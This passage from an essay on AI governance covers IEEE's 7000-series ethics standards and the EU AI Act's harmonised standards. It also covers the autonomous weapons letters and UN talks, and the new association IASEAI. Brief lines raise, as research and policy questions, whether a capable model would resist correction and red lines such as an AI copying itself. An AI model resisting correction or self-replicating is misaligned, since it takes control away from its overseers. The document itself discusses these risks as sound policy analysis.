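5. **Revision.** A standard normally stays active for ten years. The committee can revise it at any time, and must do so before the ten years run out if it wants to keep the standard active.

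A draft can pass with the approval of less than half of the balloting group. Suppose 80 people join the group and 60 return a ballot. Up to 17 of them can abstain, because the ballot fails if abstentions reach 30 per cent of the returns. If 17 abstain, 43 votes remain and 33 must be in favour, which is 41 per cent of the group. A vote against the draft doesn't count in this calculation unless the voter explains it in a comment.

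People who dislike the result have limited grounds for appeal. The Standards Board hears complaints about procedure, but not about technical decisions. It does not consider claims based "solely on ethical considerations" and refers them to committees that deal with members' conduct. This is sensible for a standard on cables, but it means that anyone who thinks the text of an ethics standard is unethical has to win the argument before or during the ballot.

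### IEEE 7000, from values to tests

The first project in the ethics series took five years and became IEEE 7000-2021, which IEEE (2021) describes as a set of processes for considering ethical values while an organisation explores and develops a product. The standard uses a method called value-based engineering. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that an early version dates from 2016.

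In a hypothetical example, a small company wants to follow IEEE 7000 in designing a speaker that reminds people who live alone to take their tablets and messages a relative when they miss a dose.

The company starts with a "concept of operations", which describes how people will use the speaker, where its data will go and whom it will affect. Those affected include the resident, the relative, nurses and any visitors whose speech the microphone picks up. The project team has to consult representatives of all these groups.

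It then asks them about values from three ethical viewpoints: what good and harm would follow if many people used the speaker, how it might affect its users' character and habits, and which duties they think it must respect. One resident fears that her son will telephone whenever she is an hour late with a vitamin pill. The son replies that missing her heart medicine could kill her. The team sorts the answers into core values, here safety, autonomy and privacy, and works with management and the people it consulted to rank them. They decide that safety comes first for medicines on a doctor's critical list, and autonomy for everything else.

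The next task is to turn each value into requirements that an engineer can build to and test, and to look for risks that could keep those requirements from being met. The table shows the steps from one value to a test.

| Stage | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Core value | Autonomy |
| What it means for this product | Control over who learns of a missed dose |
| Ethical requirement | The resident chooses who receives messages about non-critical medicines |
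| System requirement | The resident can remove a contact by voice, and messages to that contact stop within 10 seconds |
| Risk | The speaker misunderstands residents whose speech is slurred after a stroke |
| Design change | A button that does the same thing |
| Test | At least 48 of 50 residents, 15 of them with impaired speech, remove a contact within one minute |

If only 44 residents succeed, the engineers can trace the failure through the table and tell management which value is at stake. Without the table, they might treat the failure as a minor menu fault and release the speaker anyway.

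All the numbers in the table are the company's own. IEEE 7000 does not set a pass mark or prescribe a ranking of the values. A competitor could consult the same people, put safety first for every tablet, message the son each time, and still conform to the standard if it followed the process and recorded its reasons.

### The rest of the series

By 2019 IEEE had 14 projects in the series, on subjects including children's data, news sources and facial analysis. IEEE 7001, published in 2022, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, so that a buyer can specify how much a system must explain and to whom. Work on IEEE 7003, which covers identifying and reducing algorithmic bias, was under way by early 2019, but the standard was not published until January 2025. Both standards were still within their ten-year life in 2026. IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers fail-safe design and comes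 closest to addressing how to stop a system that has gone wrong.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A legislature can name a standard in a statute. The US Energy Policy Act of 2005, for example, required state regulators to consider adopting a provision that named an IEEE standard for connecting small generators to the electricity grid. No comparable statute appears to name a standard from the 7000 series.

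Contracts are an easier route. A city that buys software for allocating housing could require the supplier to follow IEEE 7003. The supplier would then have a contractual duty to the city, but its competitors could still ignore the standard.

Certification can also put pressure on companies, because buyers or insurers may require it. IEEE launched a certification programme for AI ethics alongside *Ethically Aligned Design*, with marks for transparency, accountability and reducing bias. The marks have no legal effect unless a law or contract requires them.

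The EU's arrangement is more systematic. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators must assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method is good enough, so most will probably prefer the standard.

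### Why IEEE's standards do not qualify by themselves

A 2012 EU regulation allows only three bodies to produce harmonised standards: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations from European countries. IEEE is a US-based society of individuals and companies, so the European Commission cannot ask it to write harmonised standards.

The text of IEEE 7000 can still enter European law indirectly. ISO published it as an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, in November 2022 (ISO, 2022). CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, that make it easier to adopt their standards. The European bodies could adopt the text, adapt it to the AI Act and offer it to the Commission, which would decide whether to cite it. At each stage, someone other than IEEE would decide, and the text could change.

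The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house science service, examined how useful IEEE's work would be for this purpose. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, compared eight IEEE documents with the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They found valuable material on bias, human oversight, record-keeping and risk management:

- **Bias.** The draft of IEEE 7003 was comprehensive and considerably further advanced than the equivalent work at ISO and IEC. They recommended finding a way to use it in Europe.
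- **Transparency.** The draft of IEEE 7001 gave useful guidance on helping people understand a system and on logging its decisions, so that investigators could examine an incident. But its highest levels demanded explanations that might depend on experimental methods, and the Commission wanted methods that were already robust.
- **Risk management.** IEEE 7000 was more prescriptive than the other international standards they reviewed, and more focused on the product. But it covered mainly the early design stages, while the Act also requires companies to manage risk during operation and after sale.

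The comparison is the best independent assessment of the series, but it has limits. IEEE supplied the documents, several of them still drafts, and the researchers judged what the texts covered, not whether products designed with them were safer. They encouraged European standards writers to borrow from IEEE, but expected the European standards to rely mostly on ISO and IEC.

The Joint Research Centre's later study, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, found that the international standards under consideration covered part of the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC planned to fill many of the remaining gaps with their own standards. IEEE's experts can influence those standards, but mainly by joining a national delegation or persuading people already on one.

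### The European standards in late 2026

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards by April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the deadline. According to the Joint Research Centre, the drafters found it hard to agree even on which new projects they needed and what each should cover. The Irish Computer Society's *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links the difficulty to the wide range of participants, from large companies to small firms and civil society groups.

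In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on the AI Act standards, and a draft on quality management went out for public comment that month. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers, still described the standards as work in progress. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported. By early October 2026 the Commission had apparently not cited any AI Act standard in the Official Journal, so no company could yet claim the presumption of conformity.

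The delay weakens one argument for relying on professional expertise, because knowledgeable people worked on these standards for more than three years without producing a finished set for companies. It also gives IEEE an opportunity. A company preparing for 2027 can already use IEEE 7003 to organise its work on bias, although the regulator need not accept the result.

### Who uses the standards

Very little is known about how many organisations follow the 7000 series, because they can use a standard without registering with IEEE or telling anyone. The clearest sign of recognition is ISO's decision to adopt IEEE 7000, which required other standards experts to find the text acceptable. NATO also lists the standard in an online catalogue, as *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, but the listing doesn't show that any military project has used it.

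There is even less evidence about whether following IEEE 7000 makes designs less harmful. A convincing study would give similar design tasks to several teams, have only some of them follow the standard, and ask independent reviewers to look for harm in the finished designs. This would be expensive, but it would cost much less than requiring a whole industry to adopt a process that made no difference.

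### Company influence and cost

Companies pay many of the engineers who write standards, and those companies have an interest in rules that their products already meet. IEEE SA's rules deal with this conflict of interest more thoroughly than most associations' rules do. Participants must disclose their employer and anyone else who funds their work. No single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of a balloting group. If the Standards Board finds that one organisation dominates a project, it usually combines the votes of everyone affiliated with that organisation into one.

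These safeguards work better against one powerful company than against companies in general. In a balloting group of 30, ten voters could work for firms that sell AI systems and ten more for firms that buy them. The group would meet the one-third limit on each category, yet businesses would hold two-thirds of the votes. Voters also choose their own category. The limit applies only to the ballot, but much of the influence lies in writing the draft, which takes years of meetings that an employer can pay for and a small charity usually cannot. Participation also depends on US law, which in 2019 led IEEE to temporarily restrict Huawei employees' role as peer reviewers.

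Standards bodies traditionally sell their documents, often for more than a hundred dollars each, so people may have to pay to read a rule that affects them. IEEE has largely resolved this problem for its ethics series by making many of the standards free, though people still have to pay to vote on drafts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them can override the publishers' copyright.

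### Process, outcomes and frontier models

Critics of process standards have a stronger case, because a company can hold every meeting that IEEE 7000 requires, fill in the register and still sell something harmful. ISO's edition states that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness or privacy. Its defenders can reply that no single fairness threshold would suit both a medicine reminder and a program that screens job applicants. The process also produces a written record that an auditor, a court or a journalist can examine. That is a good reason to require it, but the record does not prove that a product is safe. For well-understood products, regulators should also set limits on the outcome.

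The series has little for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. IEEE 7000 depends on describing how people will use a product and consulting those it affects. A company can do that for a tablet reminder, but hardly for a model that hundreds of millions of people use for purposes its developers never considered. IEEE has newer projects on language models, including one on management platforms for models specialised in a particular field. A committee recommended approving changes to that project in September 2025, according to minutes from IEEE SA (2025). The project is useful to companies running such models, but it has little to do with the corrigibility and review boards in the 2016 draft.

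Caution is reasonable because a standard should describe methods that already work, and researchers have not settled how to test whether a very capable model would resist correction. If IEEE standardised an immature test, companies could pass it and claim more safety than they had achieved. The process is also slow. The bias standard took nearly six years from its appearance in the 2019 list of projects to publication, while developers replace their leading models several times a year.

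IEEE's rules offer a partial solution. For fast-changing technology, a committee can write a "trial-use" standard, which expires after three years and is open to users' comments until then. It still needs a ballot and the Board's approval. A committee could write a trial-use standard on when a developer must call in a review board, and what information the reviewers must receive, before anyone has solved the technical problem.

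## The autonomous weapons letters launched at IJCAI

IEEE left autonomous weapons out of the 2019 edition of its book on AI ethics. By then AI researchers had themselves raised the subject with governments, in two open letters and a pledge that they released at IJCAI conferences.

| | Buenos Aires, July 2015 | Melbourne, August 2017 | Stockholm, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Open letter | Open letter | Pledge |
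| Main organisers | Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh, Future of Life Institute | Toby Walsh and others | Future of Life Institute, with Toby Walsh |
| Signatories at launch | Over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers, nearly 1,000 others | 116 company founders from 26 countries | Over 160 companies and organisations, 2,400 individuals |
| Request | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | A way to protect people from these weapons | Strong international norms, regulations and laws |
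| Addressee | None in the text; the UN in the press release | States in the UN weapons talks | Governments and their leaders |

### The letter of 2015

Russell, who later co-chaired the ethics chapter of AAAI's 2025 report, became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against "killer robots". In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls that he first suggested a professional code forbidding computer scientists from designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. ACM did not include such a rule in its 2018 Code.

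In April 2015 Russell spoke as an invited expert at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked what he said, but the Americans and British did not. He and other supporters of a treaty decided they needed more than presentations. On 28 July he and Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter at a press conference in Buenos Aires.

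The signatories argued that autonomous weapons were feasible within years, and that if any major power developed them, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or expensive materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and to reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against the whole field of AI, and compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

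The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. It does not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control", and states could disagree about both. The letter does not mention the UN, but the organisers named it as the addressee in their press release, Robohub's *World’s leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015). Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

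A day after the launch, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted signatures from over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 other people. By 2022 Russell put the totals at 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and the letter's web page showed 34,378 signatures in May 2026. On Russell's figures, about one signatory in seven was an AI researcher, so most of the signatures are evidence of public support rather than of opinion in the field.

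### The founders' letter and the pledge

Walsh released the 2017 letter as IJCAI opened in Melbourne. A new UN expert group on autonomous weapons was due to hold its first meeting that week, but the UN had cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders regretted the delay and offered technical advice from their engineers. They asked states to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid the weapons' destabilising effects.

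The letter does not contain the word "ban", but the press release, Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), describes the founders as urging the UN to ban the weapons. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious. A diplomat who read only the press release would have overestimated what the 116 founders had agreed to. Some of the founders were existing supporters, including academics with their own companies such as Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both signed the 2015 letter.

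The 2018 pledge went further because the signatories promised that they themselves would "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). Their stated reason, quoted in Fortune (2018), was that strong international laws did not yet exist. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, announced the pledge in Stockholm. The signatories included DeepMind, University College London and two AI associations, EurAI and the Swedish AI Society. Conn mentions no procedure for checking whether anyone kept the promise.

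### IJCAI's part

IJCAI's trustees apparently never adopted an official position on autonomous weapons, but the conference was more than a venue for the letters. The press conference that presented the 2015 letter also opened the meeting, and the programme included a talk by Russell on killer robots and what a good AI researcher should do about them. Francesca Rossi, then IJCAI's president, signed the letter. Two years later, Walsh organised the founders' letter while serving on the conference committee, and his press release referred journalists to IJCAI's executive secretary for passes.

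AAAI also took no position, but the 2015 press release used its name often. The selected list of signatories identified six people as past presidents of AAAI, Rossi as IJCAI president and Gerhard Brewka as a past president of ECCAI (now EurAI). Tegmark advertised that 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations had signed. All these presidents had signed as individuals.

EurAI came closest to taking an official position. It signed the 2018 pledge in its own name and helped organise that year's IJCAI. Its board, elected by its General Assembly, could reasonably approve such a commitment. But the evidence for the signature is Conn's announcement for the Future of Life Institute, and Conn does not say who at EurAI decided to sign.

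At the same 2015 conference, Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired a panel on whether anyone could speak for the field. *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) collects written answers from the panellists and others. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, wrote that researchers had no consensus on AI in military systems. He wanted AAAI to organise debates, and its ethics committee to publish papers that set out the full range of views fairly.

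Barbara Grosz of Harvard University had signed the letter, but she thought AI societies should be wary of taking political stances. She asked which members would decide a society's opinion, and how many would have to dissent before it was no longer the society's. She suggested that members who wanted political action work through organisations that exist to influence policy. Signing the letter was consistent with this view because her signature did not commit other members who might oppose a ban.

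Russell agreed that the signatories spoke only for themselves, but he thought a society with broad membership and a democratic constitution could legitimately speak for the AI field. He cited the American Physical Society's policy on nuclear testing and the American Medical Association's ban on its members taking part in executions. He proposed a clear, deliberative procedure for dealing with dissent, and argued that a society that stays silent is still responsible for the predictable results.

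Russell's argument shows that an AI society may consider a position on weapons, but not that AAAI's members would have voted for one. AAAI could have found out by asking them, which would also have answered most of Grosz's questions.

### Why the difference matters to a diplomat

In 2015, many leading researchers wanted a ban, including several who had run IJCAI or AAAI, but neither organization had taken that position.

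The letter did not show how many researchers disagreed with it, since people who oppose a letter don't sign it. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reports that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed. He also cites two estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide, 22,400 and 300,000, so the signatories were equivalent to between 1.5 and 20 per cent of the field.

An official position would also have given governments someone to deal with afterwards, because an association can authorise a delegate to answer questions, comment on a draft treaty and return the following year. Russell and Walsh did much of this work, but they had no mandate from the other signatories to accept a compromise. They did, however, publish a clear demand within months of the Geneva meeting, while AAAI's council might have taken years to agree on a weaker one.

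### The talks in Geneva and New York

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

States were discussing autonomous weapons before the researchers wrote to them. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, published a report on the subject in 2013. The UN's disarmament chief at the time recalls in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that she brought it to governments' attention. The CCW's members agreed late that year to discuss the matter and first met on it in 2014. In December 2016 they agreed to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, according to Stop Killer Robots (2017),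 the coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, whereas members of the UN's newer Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity.

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because a machine cannot be held accountable. The principles are not binding and prohibit nothing. States also still defined "autonomous weapon" differently. Russell told a committee of the UK Parliament that Britain set such a high standard for autonomy that its promise never to develop these weapons ruled out only "weapons that may never exist".

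Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3 and led to consultations in New York. Such resolutions show how isolated the opponents are, but they are not binding.

Meanwhile, the expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 without deciding whether the agreement should be binding, according to *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (Prompt Media, 2026). Before the CCW's review conference in November, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Their joint statement, *Global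 Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), credits independent experts with clarifying the risks, but no AI association joined the statement.

The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November without that mandate. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Diplomats said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Delegates spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

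They agreed to give the expert group two more years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the group can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

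The new mandate is progress because the group's task is now to write an agreement, not just to list what one might contain. But any state can still block the result in 2028, thirteen years after the letter from Buenos Aires. Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for negotiations outside the CCW, where willing states could proceed without the others. The countries most able to build advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out of such a treaty.

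### Do researchers have leverage?

Belfield makes the fullest case that AI researchers can influence decisions about weapons, both as experts whose knowledge governments need and as employees whom companies struggle to replace.

People working in AI are more persuasive as experts when the subject is new and uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, when they act before the terms of the debate are fixed, and when they agree. They have more power as employees when their skills are scarce, when their employer depends on consumers' goodwill, and when they are willing to leave. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

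His best evidence concerns employers and universities:

- **KAIST.** In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of this South Korean university because they believed that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons.
- **Google.** The same month, 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

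In both cases the researchers could withhold something the institution needed. They have much less to withhold from a government, which can hire a defence contractor instead, and diplomats in Geneva don't lose staff if they ignore an open letter. Belfield accepts that activism had not produced a ban or stopped military research, but he credits researchers with helping to put autonomous weapons on the international agenda and with complicating the US military's relations with technology companies.

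The claim about the agenda is the hardest to prove. Walsh said in 2017 that the 2015 letter had helped start formal talks. It may have, since the decision to hold them came 17 months after the letter. But states had been meeting on the subject since 2014, and Human Rights Watch and others were already pressing them to go further. Researchers such as Russell also advised delegates in person, so any influence experts had might owe little to the letters. Better evidence would be statements from delegations citing the letter as a reason for changing their position. Belfield interviewed anonymous diplomats but does not report what they told him about this.

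Belfield is also close to the people he studied. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed the 2015 letter. These ties do not make Belfield's examples wrong, and he says that the researchers' future influence is uncertain. He expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which could weaken researchers' bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. He also doubted that a larger field would remain as united.

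Google's later conduct supports some of that caution. In 2018, after the Maven protest, it promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. Researchers can win a concession from an employer while they are organised and hard to replace, but the company can withdraw it later, whereas a treaty would be much harder to reverse.

The campaign united researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. AAAI's 2025 panel noted this, though Russell, a leader of the campaign, co-chaired the relevant chapter.

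### Arguments against a ban

Russell considers the protection of civilians perhaps the most serious argument for autonomous weapons. American and British delegations have argued that software could identify targets faster and more accurately than people do, and so reduce the risk to bystanders. Russell replies that this argument assumes armies would use the weapons much as they now use remotely piloted drones. More civilians could die, even if each attack were more accurate, if more groups used the weapons, more often and in less clear situations.

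A hypothetical army carries out 100 strikes a year and kills 50 civilians. Autonomous weapons halve the deaths per strike, but they are so cheap that the army carries out 300 strikes a year and kills 75 civilians. Nobody knows whether real armies would behave this way, so the example shows only that greater accuracy does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Russell worries most about deliberate killing. He imagines a shipping container holding a million tiny armed drones that one person could send to attack a city or an ethnic group.

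Another objection is that nobody could verify a ban. A drone that needs its operator's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, because the difference is in the software. Russell worked for more than a decade on verifying the nuclear test ban, and he discussed the difficulty of verification, among other subjects, in Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). The 2015 and 2017 letters do not address verification. The 2015 signatories pointed instead to earlier bans, including the ban on biological weapons. Most states appear to respect that treaty, which has no inspection system, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The precedent therefore suggests that a ban can create a strong norm, but not that it would stop a determined government.

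In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house to look for a compromise. They considered banning only small weapons that target people, with a minimum weight and explosive charge for anything still allowed. An 1868 declaration had banned small exploding projectiles in a similar way. Inspectors could check a drone's size more easily than its software. Russell thought such a ban would be better than nothing, but agreeing to it would mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill, and he expected a black market in the smaller weapons. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Trager suggests trying to stop the technology from spreading instead, because the major powers will not agree to give it up. That might keep drone swarms from terrorists, but it would leave the most capable armies free to build them.

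Critics also object that AI researchers are not experts on war. This criticism grew after November 2017, when Russell and the Future of Life Institute showed delegates in Geneva *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of tiny drones kill politicians and students. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, criticised the film and, in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), called for a discussion that included soldiers, lawyers and political scientists as well as engineers. *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (Ford, 2020), a paper by a senior US arms control official, warned against "sensationalized simplifications".

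The researchers' view of feasibility was well founded. In 2015 some arms control campaigners thought the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. In 2017 Russia's ambassador still estimated 25 or 30 years. A UN report later described Turkish-made Kargu drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, which Russell takes as proof that autonomous weapons are already in use. The passage he quotes does not establish whether a person approved each attack, and *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that public information about such attacks often leaves this unclear. Even so, the technology arrived much sooner than the ambassador predicted.

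The signatories had less authority for their claims about strategy, such as the near certainty of an arms race. Russell answers this partly by citing people with military experience who share his concern. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, told Congress in 2017 that it was not reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. The Pentagon nevertheless continued to oppose a treaty. An association advising on these weapons could ask researchers what the technology can do, and military and legal experts how governments would use it.

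## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

Stuart Russell argued in 2015 that a society with broad membership and a democratic constitution could legitimately speak for the AI field. In 2024 he helped found a new society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Its founders created it because of AI risk, whereas AAAI, ACM and IEEE took up the subject long after they began.

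### Why its founders wanted a new body

CDAC Network, an alliance of humanitarian organisations that has joined IASEAI, traces the association's origins to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, but progress towards cooperation then stalled. In May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell began work on what CDAC calls "a global civil-society voice" for safe and ethical AI. The association became a non-profit corporation in November 2024, with its headquarters in Paris.

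This account explains why the founders acted in 2024 but not why they thought the existing societies were inadequate, though the societies' records suggest why. AAAI had taken no official position on autonomous weapons or loss of control, and ACM's policy committees spent much of their time on questions that government agencies had chosen. Anyone who wanted either society to demand binding limits on AI would have had to persuade leaders who answered to members with many other interests.

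As a new association, IASEAI could start with the demand already agreed. Barbara Grosz had asked in 2015 how many members must dissent before an opinion is no longer the society's. IASEAI largely avoided that question, since people who reject its aims have little reason to join.

### Members, leaders and money

IASEAI has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC. That is about a third as many as AAAI had at the end of 2023. Organisations can join as affiliates. Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI is one, and so is ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, which joined by invitation. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of a webinar that IASEAI held in January 2026, gives the number of affiliates as 136.

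Russell is president. The webinar summary lists him as "President pro tempore", or temporary president, and Mark Nitzberg as interim executive director. A Council develops the association's policies and advises on strategy in community, research, policy and education. Several of its members have worked on AI risk through other bodies. Francesca Rossi of IBM organised AAAI's 2025 panel, and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, helped run the 2022 ethics review at NeurIPS.

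Helen McElhinney, CDAC's executive director, was appointed to IASEAI's first Council, whereas AAAI's members elect their councillors. A new association has to appoint its first leaders because it has no members yet to elect them. But unless members choose those leaders' successors, IASEAI will not have the democratic constitution that Russell thought a society needed.

According to Stellar Moments, volunteers ran the whole association in January 2026, and it accepted no gifts from companies. It does accept money from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (July 2026), lists a recommended $1.95 million for general support, about 44 per cent of AAAI's total spending in 2024.

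The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter and worked with Russell on the autonomous weapons campaign. A grant for general support leaves IASEAI free to decide how to spend it, but an association that came to depend on the institute for funding would find it harder to oppose the institute's policies. AAAI doesn't have this problem because it earns most of its income from conferences and membership.

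At least one Council member has publicly disagreed with the institute. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, co-wrote a 2023 statement criticising the pause letter for concentrating on hypothetical dangers.

### The first conference

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that researches and coordinates economic policy. Attendance was free but by invitation only, and applicants had to submit a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects. AAAI's 2025 panel put attendance at 700, while CDAC put it at "thousands", which may include people who watched the livestream.

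The programme had more than 40 talks, on subjects from disinformation to AI alignment. The listed speakers included the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. The neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio attended, and Hinton gave a keynote, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. Aida Brankovic, of an Australian centre for digital health, presented guidelines on the ethical risks of software that helps doctors make decisions.

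This mixture was consistent with AAAI's report the following month, in which Russell and Vincent Conitzer argued against separating ethics from safety.

### The call to action and the governments' summit

The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, researchers and civil society. Three days later, governments opened their AI Action Summit in the same city. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reports participants from over 100 countries. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also published the text, which lists six main priorities. The table compares these priorities with three of the call's central recommendations.

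| Subject | IASEAI's call | The summit's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| International action | Global cooperation on AI | More international cooperation, to promote coordination in governance |
| Safety | Binding standards | AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", taking international frameworks into account |
| Research | More public funding | None about research; some members launched a platform for "public interest AI" |

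The two texts are closest on cooperation, which can apply to almost anything governments do, and far apart on safety. The summit's statement included "safe" as one of seven adjectives in one of its priorities and left each government to decide what "safe" required. The other priorities concerned access to AI, innovation and competition, jobs, and sustainability. The statement also covered only civil uses of AI, so it excluded the autonomous weapons that Russell had spent a decade trying to restrict.

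About 60 countries signed the statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. According to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), US Vice President JD Vance argued that too much regulation could "strangle" AI and that safety concerns should not overshadow American leadership. The British government objected instead that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

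A more precise text might have resolved the British objection, but Vance objected to the kind of rule IASEAI wanted. If his government would not sign a voluntary statement that imposed no safety rules, it was not going to accept binding standards. An agreement without the United States would leave out the home country of most leading AI companies.

The call probably had no effect on the summit statement, because officials usually negotiate such texts well before leaders arrive, and IASEAI published its recommendations with only a weekend left before the summit. The timing was better for publicity, since delegates and journalists were already gathering in Paris. Even so, safety campaigners at the summit complained that governments had set their concerns aside in favour of economic benefits, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher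 says*.

### Priorities for 2026

IASEAI's Council began with about 50 proposals for 2026 and narrowed them down. The webinar summary lists five priorities for policy:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine
- privacy for conversations with AI, so that companies do not share them or train on them
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
- "red lines", meaning things no AI system may do, such as copying itself or giving advice on biological weapons
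- rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent on them.

These are plans, and the Council had apparently not yet adopted a detailed position on any of them. They vary greatly in difficulty. The EU's AI Act already contains a version of the right to know, and McElhinney chairs a working group on a broader right that would cover AI systems that make decisions about people. No government has adopted anything like the full set of red lines.

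The proposal on weapons might include a binding rule for IASEAI's members, of the kind Russell first suggested in 2013. IASEAI could probably agree on such a rule much more easily than ACM could, but the rule would have less effect at IASEAI, because an engineer who designs autonomous weapons is unlikely to be a member and could leave the association without harming their career.

### Work with governments and international bodies

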